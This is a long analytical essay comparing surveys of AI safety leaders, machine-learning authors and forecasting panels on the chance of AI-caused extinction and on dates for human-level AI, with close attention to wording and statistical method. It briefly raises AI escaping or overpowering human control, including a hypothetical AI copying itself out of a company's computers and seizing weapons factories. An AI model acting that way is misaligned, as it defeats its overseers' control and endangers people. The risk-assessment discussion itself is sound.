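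Alignment researchers inside the companies also disagree. In SMARTmania's account of the Palisade Research interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda put it at at least 10%, and called even that absurdly high. Nanda's minimum is the same as the median among machine-learning authors.

### Comparing the newest figures

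| | Summit attendees | Machine-learning authors |
|---|---|---|
| **Date of survey** | February 2026 | December 2024 |
| **Answers** | 59 | 1,489 |
| **Outcome** | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| **Cause** | Any | AI |
| **Deadline** | 2100 | None in the general version |
| **Median** | 25% | 10% |
| **Mean** | 34% | 18% |
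| **Share giving at least 25%** | At least half | 26% |

The mismatches affect the gap in different directions. Removing the 2100 deadline could only have raised the summit estimates, because a catastrophe this century also counts as a catastrophe at any time in the future. The estimates could only have fallen if the question had been restricted to AI, because some attendees will have included nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The AI Impacts question also covers only disempowerment as severe as extinction, while the summit question would include a milder kind, so this difference too probably makes the gap look larger than it would with identical questions.

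The difference in dates is unlikely to explain much by itself. The mean for the general question rose by two points in the roughly fourteen months between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI. The same amount of time passed between the 2024 round and the summit survey, so another rise of that size would bring the mean for machine-learning authors to about 20% by February 2026, still well below 34%. Their estimates might have risen faster in 2025, when AI systems improved quickly, but they would have had to rise about seven times as fast to reach 34%.

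Chance is an even weaker explanation, because the 16-point difference in means is much larger than the margins of error. If the 59 attendees were a random sample of safety leaders, the margin on their mean would be about six points either way, compared with about one for machine-learning authors. But the attendees were not a random sample, and the margin of error doesn't cover the effects of selection.

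The most serious mismatch is in who was surveyed. A summit attendee might run a charity, advise a government or fund research without ever having trained a model. In the same survey, only 15% of respondents picked technical AI safety research as one of the areas that most needed more resources. This shows that the summit represents a wider movement than alignment research, but not how many respondents do technical work, since a technical researcher might sensibly think that other areas are more neglected. The 25% median could overstate or understate alignment researchers' view, depending on whether technical researchers are less or more worried than their colleagues in advocacy.

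In 2023, AI Impacts compared machine-learning authors in industry with those in universities, and the median estimate in both groups was at least 5%. Companies of every kind employ machine-learning authors, so this is weak evidence about the people who train frontier models. But it is some evidence that concern among machine-learning authors doesn't come entirely from academics with no stake in the industry.

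### How much the two populations overlap

About a quarter of machine-learning authors put the risk at 25% or more, the median among summit attendees. At least a quarter of summit attendees put it at 14% or less, which would not be unusual among machine-learning authors, half of whom said 10% or more.

One way to measure the overlap is to compare the 16-point gap between the means with the standard deviation, which describes how far answers typically lie from the average. The standard deviation was 24 points among the summit attendees. Kauk gives 23 points for machine-learning authors in 2023, and the 2024 figure is probably similar. The gap is therefore about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The average heights of adult men and women differ by nearly two standard deviations, so height is a much better guide to someone's sex than a risk estimate is to whether they attended the summit.

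Machine-learning authors far outnumber safety leaders, so even a minority of them is a large group. In the 2024 survey, 26% of 1,489 respondents, or about 387 people, put the risk at 25% or more. About 30 summit attendees did so. Machine-learning authors therefore make up about 93% of the people in the two surveys who gave estimates that high.

So someone who reports a high risk does not necessarily work in AI safety. The groups' estimates overlap, but their views still differ. Half of machine-learning authors put the risk below 10%, compared with fewer than a quarter of summit attendees. Very high estimates are also more common among attendees, 15% of whom gave 70% or more, compared with about 5% of machine-learning authors in 2023.

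### Field's direct comparison

Field gave every group the same statements, which avoids the problem of mismatched questions. One statement was that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Safety researchers firmly disagreed, with a mean of 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while academics (3.27) and people in industry (3.57) leaned slightly towards agreeing.

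That is a large difference, but it is based on very few safety researchers. Field classed 9% of his respondents, or about ten people, as safety researchers, and only about seven of them seem to have responded to this statement. Their mean answer was 1.57, and seven is the only group size below fourteen for which whole-number answers can give that mean (11 divided by 7).

We can work out how uncertain their average is without seeing the individual answers. The smallest possible spread comes from three people answering 1 and four answering 2, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The largest comes from six people answering 1 and one person answering 5, with a standard deviation of 1.51. For seven people, the usual 95% margin of error is 2.45 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of seven, so the two extremes are

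$$2.45 \times \frac{0.53}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.45 \times \frac{1.51}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 1.4$$

With the larger margin, the safety researchers' average would still reach only about 2.97, below the academics' 3.27. This formula is rough for so few answers, and the academics' average has its own margin of error. But even if three more safety researchers had responded and all had strongly agreed that people overstate the risks, the average for the ten would have been 2.6, still lower than in either of the other groups.

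The way Field found these people is a bigger concern than their number. Most of his safety researchers came from a single fellowship, whose members attend the same talks, read the same papers and talk to each other. Seven of them may provide little more information than two or three people chosen independently. A fellowship run by a more sceptical group of safety researchers might have produced a noticeably higher average.

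The average was 0.3 higher in industry than in academia, which is too small a difference to show that working for a company makes people more dismissive of risk, although it is in the direction we would expect if it did. If answers within each group typically varied by about one point, Field would have needed around 85 people in each group to distinguish a difference of that size from chance, and he had only 111 in total. "Industry" also covers many kinds of work besides capabilities research at frontier companies, so his industry group isn't a sample of those researchers.

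Field's 111 respondents agreed with each other more than these averages suggest, since 78% of them thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the academics and industry staff who doubted the more alarming claims therefore still thought the subject deserved their colleagues' attention. We also can't convert the averages into risk estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might agree that people overstate it if they are thinking of a colleague who says 90%. Similarly, someone who puts it at 5% might disagree because everyone around them says zero.

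## Whether the groups expect human-level AI at different dates

People prominent in AI safety expect human-level AI earlier than machine-learning authors do, but the surveys differ so much that the real difference may be only a few years. Leaders of frontier companies give dates at least as early as the safety group's, so an early date is not a reliable sign that someone works in AI safety. Among safety leaders, early dates are only weakly associated with high risk estimates.

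### Machine-learning authors since 2016

AI Impacts asks machine-learning authors when HLMI will be feasible, assuming scientific work continues without major disruption. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2032, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so another analyst could get a somewhat different date from the same answers.

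Grace and colleagues give that year as 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio reports 2042 as the estimate in December 2024.

Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. Grace and colleagues also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which implies 2059. Rounding probably explains the difference. The survey ran from June to August, so a wait of nearly 37 and a half years would end around New Year 2060, and either year would be a fair report.

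The expected wait for HLMI therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date hardly moved, so most of that drop was due to the passage of time. The date moved much more between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. In the 2023 survey, the average curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. When the team asked about the automation of every occupation rather than every task, the forecast date in the latest round was 2098.

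### Three surveys with three targets

| Group | Median date | Date of survey | What must exist by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety leaders at the summit** | 2033 | February 2026 | AI that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people |
| **Machine-learning authors** | 2042 | December 2024 | Unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
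| **Forecasting Research Institute's experts** | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | A commercial system that most of the panel agrees is AGI, on a demanding definition |

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry. For the 2026 question, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is easier to meet than the other two in one respect, because it excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. But a system that beat nearly all accountants, programmers and lawyers would still fall short if good architects outperformed it.

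The 2050 date also applies only if AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that condition, they put a 50% chance on 2050 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would happen in about 2058 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is fairer to compare 2058 than 2050 with an unconditional 50% date.

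The panel also had to forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. Answers to this kind of question are easy to misreport. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter said the institute had corrected its report after critics objected that the report presented such forecasts about panellists' opinions as plain probabilities.

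So the 17-year gap between the summit's 2033 and LEAP's 2050 doesn't measure how much more cautious LEAP's experts are. The same experts expected rapid progress on a narrower target. Their median forecast was that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Many of them apparently think AI will take much longer to outdo the best people in every office profession.

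The comparison between summit attendees and machine-learning authors is closer, and the gap is nine years. Part of that gap probably comes from the form of the question. The summit organisers asked attendees to name the year in which AGI would have a 50% chance. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for years in this way, but asks the other half for the probability of HLMI by certain fixed years, which produces later dates. In 2023, the respondents who named years put HLMI 17 years away, compared with 24 years for everyone combined. If the same ratio held in December 2024, the combined wait of 18 years would shrink to

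$$18 \times \frac{17}{24} \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

That would put HLMI at about 2037, only four years after the summit's date.

The passage of time could account for the rest. The date machine-learning authors gave moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, and the gap between the 2024 round and the summit survey was about as long as the gap between those rounds. But opinion may not have kept moving at that speed. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked the published forecasts of well-known AI forecasters and found that several moved their dates later during 2025. All the forecasters who updated between January and April 2026 then moved their dates earlier.

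The difference in definitions has the same effect, since AI that can do 90% of roles should arrive before AI that can do every task. One summit attendee said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because they expected robots to take longer. However, AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, which should have made their dates slightly earlier.

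Under an even looser definition, machine-learning authors appear to expect AGI sooner than safety leaders do. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. The poll was small, and 52.4% of respondents also said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon or have answered loosely.

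Safety leaders probably expect AGI somewhat sooner than the typical machine-learning author, but these surveys don't show how much sooner. The clearest difference is that so few summit attendees gave late dates. Half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest of all 59 was 2045, whereas Grace and colleagues describe a wide range of predictions among machine-learning authors.

Earlier forecasts from the safety field varied more. Grace and colleagues cite two for AI that would transform the economy or society. Holden Karnofsky's median, published in 2021, was 2060, and Ajeya Cotra's, published in 2022, was 2040. In 2022, machine-learning authors gave 2060 for HLMI, the same year as Karnofsky's median, but their later answers moved close to Cotra's.

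### Closeness to frontier work

The people closest to building frontier models may expect AGI soonest, whether they work on safety or capabilities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives this idea some support. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI will eventually do AI research, and whether that would set off rapid self-improvement. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere.

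Most of the current frontier researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw large obstacles that would require new ideas, and former frontier researchers had mixed views.

One frontier researcher explained how to "put it on a calendar" using data from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures how long the tasks AI systems can complete would take people. The researcher thought this length had doubled about every four months since 2024 and would reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings. That would take 20 months, so AI should be able to do a week's work by about the spring of 2027. A doctoral student saw no such trend to extend and thought that language models of the time couldn't produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so, and it is hard to train a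 model on something nobody can evaluate.

The participants had their own explanations for the division. Frontier researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out false, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. Academics described a culture where criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of failed promises about AI, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Less flattering explanations were that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the frontier companies, and that those companies need to impress investors.

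Working at the frontier might therefore shorten people's timelines, or people with short timelines might go to work there. For the same reason, Grace could not explain why AGI researchers gave dates eighteen years earlier than other AI researchers did in 2015.

Field and colleagues also didn't separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers, or collect dates in a form that allows the groups to be compared. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 took part, and ten of these came through other participants' recommendations or contacts made in a training programme for alignment researchers. If many of the frontier participants worked on safety, the division between companies and universities would partly be a division between safety researchers and everyone else. Both groups also had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one frontier researcher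 expected gradual change, not a sudden take-off.

Statements by company leaders are better evidence that short timelines aren't confined to the safety field. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that leaders of frontier laboratories were among the forecasters who expected AGI between 2027 and 2030. Only 22% of summit attendees gave AGI an even chance by 2030. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. These leaders have a commercial interest in sounding confident, and "AGI" in such statements can mean much less than HLMI. But they also decide how much to spend on computing power, and they see unreleased models before almost anyone else.

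People who do the technical work can have short timelines too. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, the former pretraining researcher, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before 2030. That would require extremely capable AI by then. He was describing his colleagues from memory and had just resigned in protest, so this is weak evidence about how many of them agree.

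Ege Erdil is a clear exception. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that helps to train AI systems to do people's jobs, yet he has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts him with Eli Lifland, who warns about AI and expects AGI sooner. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about a dangerously fast take-off, and at one point his median forecast was about 2031.

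Working close to the frontier and belonging to the safety field both seem to go with early dates, perhaps because the two groups know each other and follow the same news. The summit's narrow range suggests that even attendees who run charities or advise governments give earlier dates than academics do. Company leaders also give earlier dates than machine-learning authors, although they are not part of the safety field. FutureSearch's forecasters fit this explanation. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025, and so did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

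To find out which matters more, someone would have to put the same question to safety and capabilities staff at the frontier companies and to safety researchers elsewhere. Closeness could explain only part of the variation, though. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

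Participants in the interviews reported that researchers in China, Germany and Britain are more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than those in Silicon Valley, which fits the idea that researchers farther from the frontier are more doubtful. But in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Both findings can be true, because someone can expect machines to match people at every task fairly soon and still doubt that they will then improve themselves explosively.

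### Timelines and risk estimates

Among the 59 summit attendees, the correlation between the expected date of AGI and the risk estimate was −0.25. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the negative sign here means that people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for:

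$$(-0.25)^2 = 0.0625$$

So attendees' timelines account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. If we guessed the group's average risk estimate for every attendee, we would typically be wrong by about 24 percentage points. Taking each person's timeline into account would reduce that error to about 23 points.

With so few people, the correlation itself is uncertain. The usual method for a 95% margin of error gives

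$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(-0.25) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{59-3}}\right) \approx -0.48 \text{ to } +0.01$$

The survey's result is therefore barely consistent with no relationship, and also consistent with a fairly substantial one. The margin of error assumes a random sample, which the survey did not use.

The relationship might look stronger in a group whose expected dates varied more. All the attendees expected AGI by 2045, so nobody gave a very late date. A person who expects AGI in 2150 can hardly give it a large chance of causing extinction before 2100, the deadline in the summit question. Including such people would strengthen the correlation, even if we learned nothing new about how those who expect AGI in 2030 differ from those who expect it in 2040.

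An early date gives people a reason to worry because it leaves less time to solve the alignment problem and write laws. This may be why attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

Machine-learning authors didn't become more worried between 2022 and 2023, when their timelines shortened most. Their date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. The samples were different, and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, which removes one way timelines affect risk. Even so, if a shorter wait were very alarming in itself, we would expect these probabilities to rise at least somewhat.

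Someone can expect AGI soon and still rate the risk low, because a risk estimate depends on more than the date. Lena, the invented researcher with a 3% risk estimate, trusted governments to step in. Others may think that alignment is fairly easy, and that current models are good evidence for this because they mostly follow instructions. Or they may think that an AI able to do most office jobs would still be far from able to overpower governments. They could also consider an early arrival safer, if they think AGI built from today's language models would be easier to understand than whatever might replace those models.

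LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did, and were also more optimistic about AI's effects. Their median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts', and 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. These percentages don't measure estimates of catastrophic risk, because someone can expect a positive effect overall and still see some risk of catastrophe.

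## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Changes in wording can move researchers' forecasts of human-level AI by decades, far more than the nine-year gap between safety leaders and machine-learning authors. Wording has moved risk estimates less. In 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's different questions about catastrophe produced medians of 5% or 10%, compared with 25% among safety leaders in 2026. Wording could explain part of the risk gap, but probably not all of it.

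### Every task or every occupation

The largest known wording effect in ESPAI comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Portfolio reports that this change moved the forecast date in the December 2024 round from 2042 to 2098.

The later date is for the full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already be at or near full automation. Yet Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years between the two dates in each of the first three rounds.

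| Round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two dates haven't always moved in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 28 years later.

The team randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the gap between the answers doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation. Random groups that large should hold nearly the same opinions, so the gap must come from the questions.

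Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ. If respondents took the two descriptions to mean the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But they may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The questions differed in two other ways. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And the people asked about full automation first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable.

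The assumption about science seems too weak to explain much of the gap, because respondents would have to think a decades-long disruption very likely before it could delay their 50% date by half a century. The list of jobs is a more plausible cause. Someone who has just named "midwife" as one of the last jobs to be automated has a hard case in mind, while "every task" is easy to read as "the usual sorts of task". The team could test this by asking some respondents about full automation without the list.

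Some respondents may also have misread the question. Both versions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", but Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents could have read the question the same way, and those who did would have added years to their forecasts to allow for obstacles to adoption such as unions, licensing rules and reluctant customers.

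In 2023 the team also estimated the date indirectly. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from the 93 years for full automation. This gives the earlier date some support, although the method ignores acceleration and each answer covers only one area of AI.

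The comparison with safety leaders depends heavily on which of these questions is used. Summit attendees gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of *roles*, which sounds more like occupations than tasks. That is nine years before the machine-learning authors' date for HLMI and 65 years before their date for full automation.

### From three answers to one date

ESPAI asks for dates in two ways. In the "fixed probabilities" version, respondents say how many years will pass before the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the "fixed years" version, they give the chance that HLMI will exist within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

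The two versions of the question should produce the same date, but in 2023 respondents put HLMI 34 years away in the fixed-years version and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version. This 17-year difference, which is not visible in the combined forecast, is nearly twice the gap between safety leaders and machine-learning authors.

The team fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. The curve starts at 0%, rises, and levels off towards 100%, even if the person doubts that HLMI will ever exist. Two numbers determine its shape, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points.

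The fitted curve matters most when a date lies beyond the years that people considered. For example, Ana and Ben both give a 20% chance within 50 years. Ana also gives 4% within 10 years and 9% within 20, while Ben gives 1% and 4%. Ana's fitted curve reaches 50% after about 150 years, and Ben's after about 100. Ana gets the later date although she gave higher chances for the near future, and neither gave an opinion about dates so far away. The date for full automation is especially prone to this problem because it lies 73 years after the December 2024 survey, while the fixed-years version usually stops at 50 years.

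The average of everyone's curves is also easy to misread. Imagine that three people put the chance of HLMI by a certain year at 95%, 40% and 15%:

$$\frac{95\% + 40\% + 15\%}{3} = 50\%$$

That year would become the group's date even though only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then, so a newspaper would be wrong to write that "most experts expect it by that year."

People who think an event is almost impossible can delay the group's date considerably. If three in ten respondents give full automation practically no chance for centuries, the other seven must reach an average of

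$$\frac{0.50}{0.70} \approx 71\%$$

before the whole group reaches 50%. This may be one reason why the date for full automation is so late.

The summit organisers didn't average curves, but reported the median of the attendees' own 50% dates. The two methods can turn identical opinions into different dates. Take three people whose own 50% dates are 10, 15 and 75 years away, so that the median is 15 years. If each of them thinks the chance is the same every year, the average of their curves reaches 50% when

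$$\frac{2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/15} + 2^{-t/75}}{3} = 0.5$$

which gives *t* ≈ 19.5 years. The ESPAI method would make these people look four and a half years more cautious than the summit method would. With other answers the difference could vanish or go the other way, so we can't simply subtract it from the nine-year gap.

In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, along with open-source code that lets anyone repeat the calculation with different choices. The narrow band around the ESPAI team's average curve can also mislead readers. Grace and colleagues explain that the band became narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

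### Forecasts of colleagues' opinions

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, had a different problem, because its organisers initially misdescribed one set of answers. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels, compress years of research into days or weeks, outcompete any human software engineer, and develop new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, it would be useful but not transformative.

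A commenter objected that this summary seriously misreported the answers. Panellists had been forecasting how panel members would describe the progress made by 2030, not giving their own probability that each scenario would happen.

Two imaginary panellists show why the difference matters. Carla is certain that progress will be fairly fast and that 23% of the panel will call it "rapid". David thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it "rapid", and a 77% chance of progress so modest that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but Carla rules out the very fast progress that David takes seriously.

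Questions about colleagues' opinions have an advantage, because the institute can settle them in 2030 by asking the panel. But the answers don't measure the same thing as ordinary probabilities from safety leaders or machine-learning authors, and shouldn't be presented as if they did.

### Four descriptions of catastrophe

ESPAI also provides the best evidence on how wording affects risk estimates. Everyone who takes the survey answers the question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI, and then one of the three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, which the team assigns at random. The answers from 2023 were:

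| Outcome | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |

The deadline lowered estimates modestly, as expected. The share of people who gave at least 10% was six points lower when the question covered only the next hundred years, a difference slightly too large to put down to chance. This suggests that the summit's deadline of 2100 lowered attendees' estimates only a little, if they think about deadlines in the same way.

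When the question named loss of control as the cause, the median estimate was 10%, twice that for the general question, and the same thing happened in 2022. Naming the cause should also have lowered the estimates, because AI could destroy humanity in other ways, such as by helping someone make a virus. The difference in the final column is only four points, which could be chance. But people may also find a disaster more believable when they can picture how it would happen. If so, the effect might be weaker among safety researchers, who already have causes in mind. We don't know whether it is, because AI Impacts has randomised these questions only among machine-learning authors.

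The effect is larger in the means. The mean was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. The first figure should be at least as high, because "extremely bad" covers more outcomes and respondents could take the arrival of HLMI for granted. The format probably explains the reversal. For the first question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they had to think about the good ones too, and any probability they gave to the worst left less for the rest.

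That seven-point difference is nearly half the 16-point gap between the means for safety leaders and machine-learning authors. Comparing the summit answers with answers to the "extremely bad" question could therefore inflate the gap substantially. But the summit and general ESPAI questions have similar formats, so this effect can't explain why their answers differ.

Combining extinction with disempowerment in one question may matter more. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction, but that some evidence suggests the share is low. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues asked specialists for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 general experts on existential risk. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, from 0.49%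 to 10% for the AI experts and from 1.9% to 14% for the general experts.

Both figures are far below the 25% from the summit, though part of the difference may reflect the passage of time or the small number of specialists. Still, if both groups mostly agree about extinction and disagree about disempowerment, a question that combines the two outcomes would hide where they disagree. This evidence is only suggestive, because the AI experts in that tournament were not necessarily capabilities researchers.

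### Lower bars and vaguer questions

The word "catastrophe" can refer to disasters much smaller than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three rounds of questions to 272 AI experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual, but only five did with practical safeguards in place. These results are not necessarily more pessimistic than ESPAI's, because the examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage.

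Asking researchers whether an outcome is "plausible" can make them seem much less worried than asking how likely it is. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone can give an outcome a 5% chance without calling it plausible. The surveys also sampled different populations, so wording may not be the only reason for the gap.

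Questions about other people's fears also encourage a dismissive answer. In 2023, 55% of the ESPAI respondents who were asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of laypeople who expect armed robots. Field's statement that people overstate catastrophic risks has the same weakness.

Even broad questions about whether AI will be good or bad get inconsistent answers. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares this with its own survey, in which 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. Both samples consist of specialists, but some of the 23-point difference must still come from who answered, and we can't tell how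 much.

### A main concern and a 10% risk

In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), just 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That result and ESPAI's 10% median can both be true because the first measures how researchers rank their worries and the second measures how likely they think a particular disaster is. Suppose all 100 researchers in one field put the risk at 10%. Three consider it their main concern, and the others care more about fake videos or job losses, which they think are almost certain to happen soon. In another field, three researchers put the risk at 80% and name it as their main concern, while the other 97 put it at 1%. In both fields, 3% name existential risk as their main concern, but the median risk estimate is 10% in the first and 1% in the second.

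Prompting respondents with possible scenarios also affects their answers. When the ESPAI team did this in 2024, 43% of respondents thought that an AI causing a catastrophe deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues also point out that concern about a scenario could mean that people find it likely or that they think it would be disastrous.

However, the figures fit together only if many people who report very high risks still worry more about something else. In the 2024 ESPAI, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. If the researchers in the O'Donovan survey had similar opinions, at most

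$$\frac{3\%}{26\%} \approx \frac{1}{9}$$

of those with estimates that high named existential risk as their main concern. Perhaps the rest think the disaster is far off, or that they can do nothing about it. Or perhaps they don't fully believe their own number.

The surveys might also have reached people with different opinions. AI Impacts argues that its own method is stronger because O'Donovan and colleagues did not choose invitees transparently, received answers from only 4% of those invited, and apparently excluded a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but these are reasonable grounds for caution. The best test would be to ask the same people both questions.

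### Whether the percentages mean anything

Tim van Erven objects that ESPAI asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and he is partly right. Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that respondents may have different outcomes in mind. She says the team included severe disempowerment to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. Before each survey, the team asks test respondents to think aloud about what the questions mean, which can reveal confusing phrases but can't ensure that everyone imagines the same future.

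If vague wording were the main reason for the high numbers, specifying a cause should lower them. The loss-of-control version specifies a cause, though only in general terms, and its answers were at least as high as those to the general question. A more detailed scenario, such as an AI copying itself out of a company's computers and taking over weapons factories, might give a different result, but the answers wouldn't cover the other ways things could go wrong.

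Another objection is that people who answer 5% really mean something far smaller. Few researchers have practice estimating rare events, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a million may enter a small whole percentage because it looks low enough. Karger and colleagues showed some college graduates the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who gave ordinary percentages.

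Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Even if some answers of 0% or 1% should be tiny fractions, correcting them wouldn't affect the median. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought less. If experience with small probabilities brought the numbers down, we would expect their estimates to be lower.

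These replies are convincing about the median, but we still don't know how machine-learning authors would answer in the "1 in X" format. Grace notes that the lightning result has appeared only once, to her knowledge, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more accurate. If the format lowered machine-learning authors' estimates but not safety researchers', the true gap would be much larger than the surveys suggest.

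The most basic objection is that many respondents have no real probability in mind and give one only because the survey requires it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, almost concedes this about his own figure. According to IBTimes Australia, he said "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and then said 10% seemed a reasonable guess.

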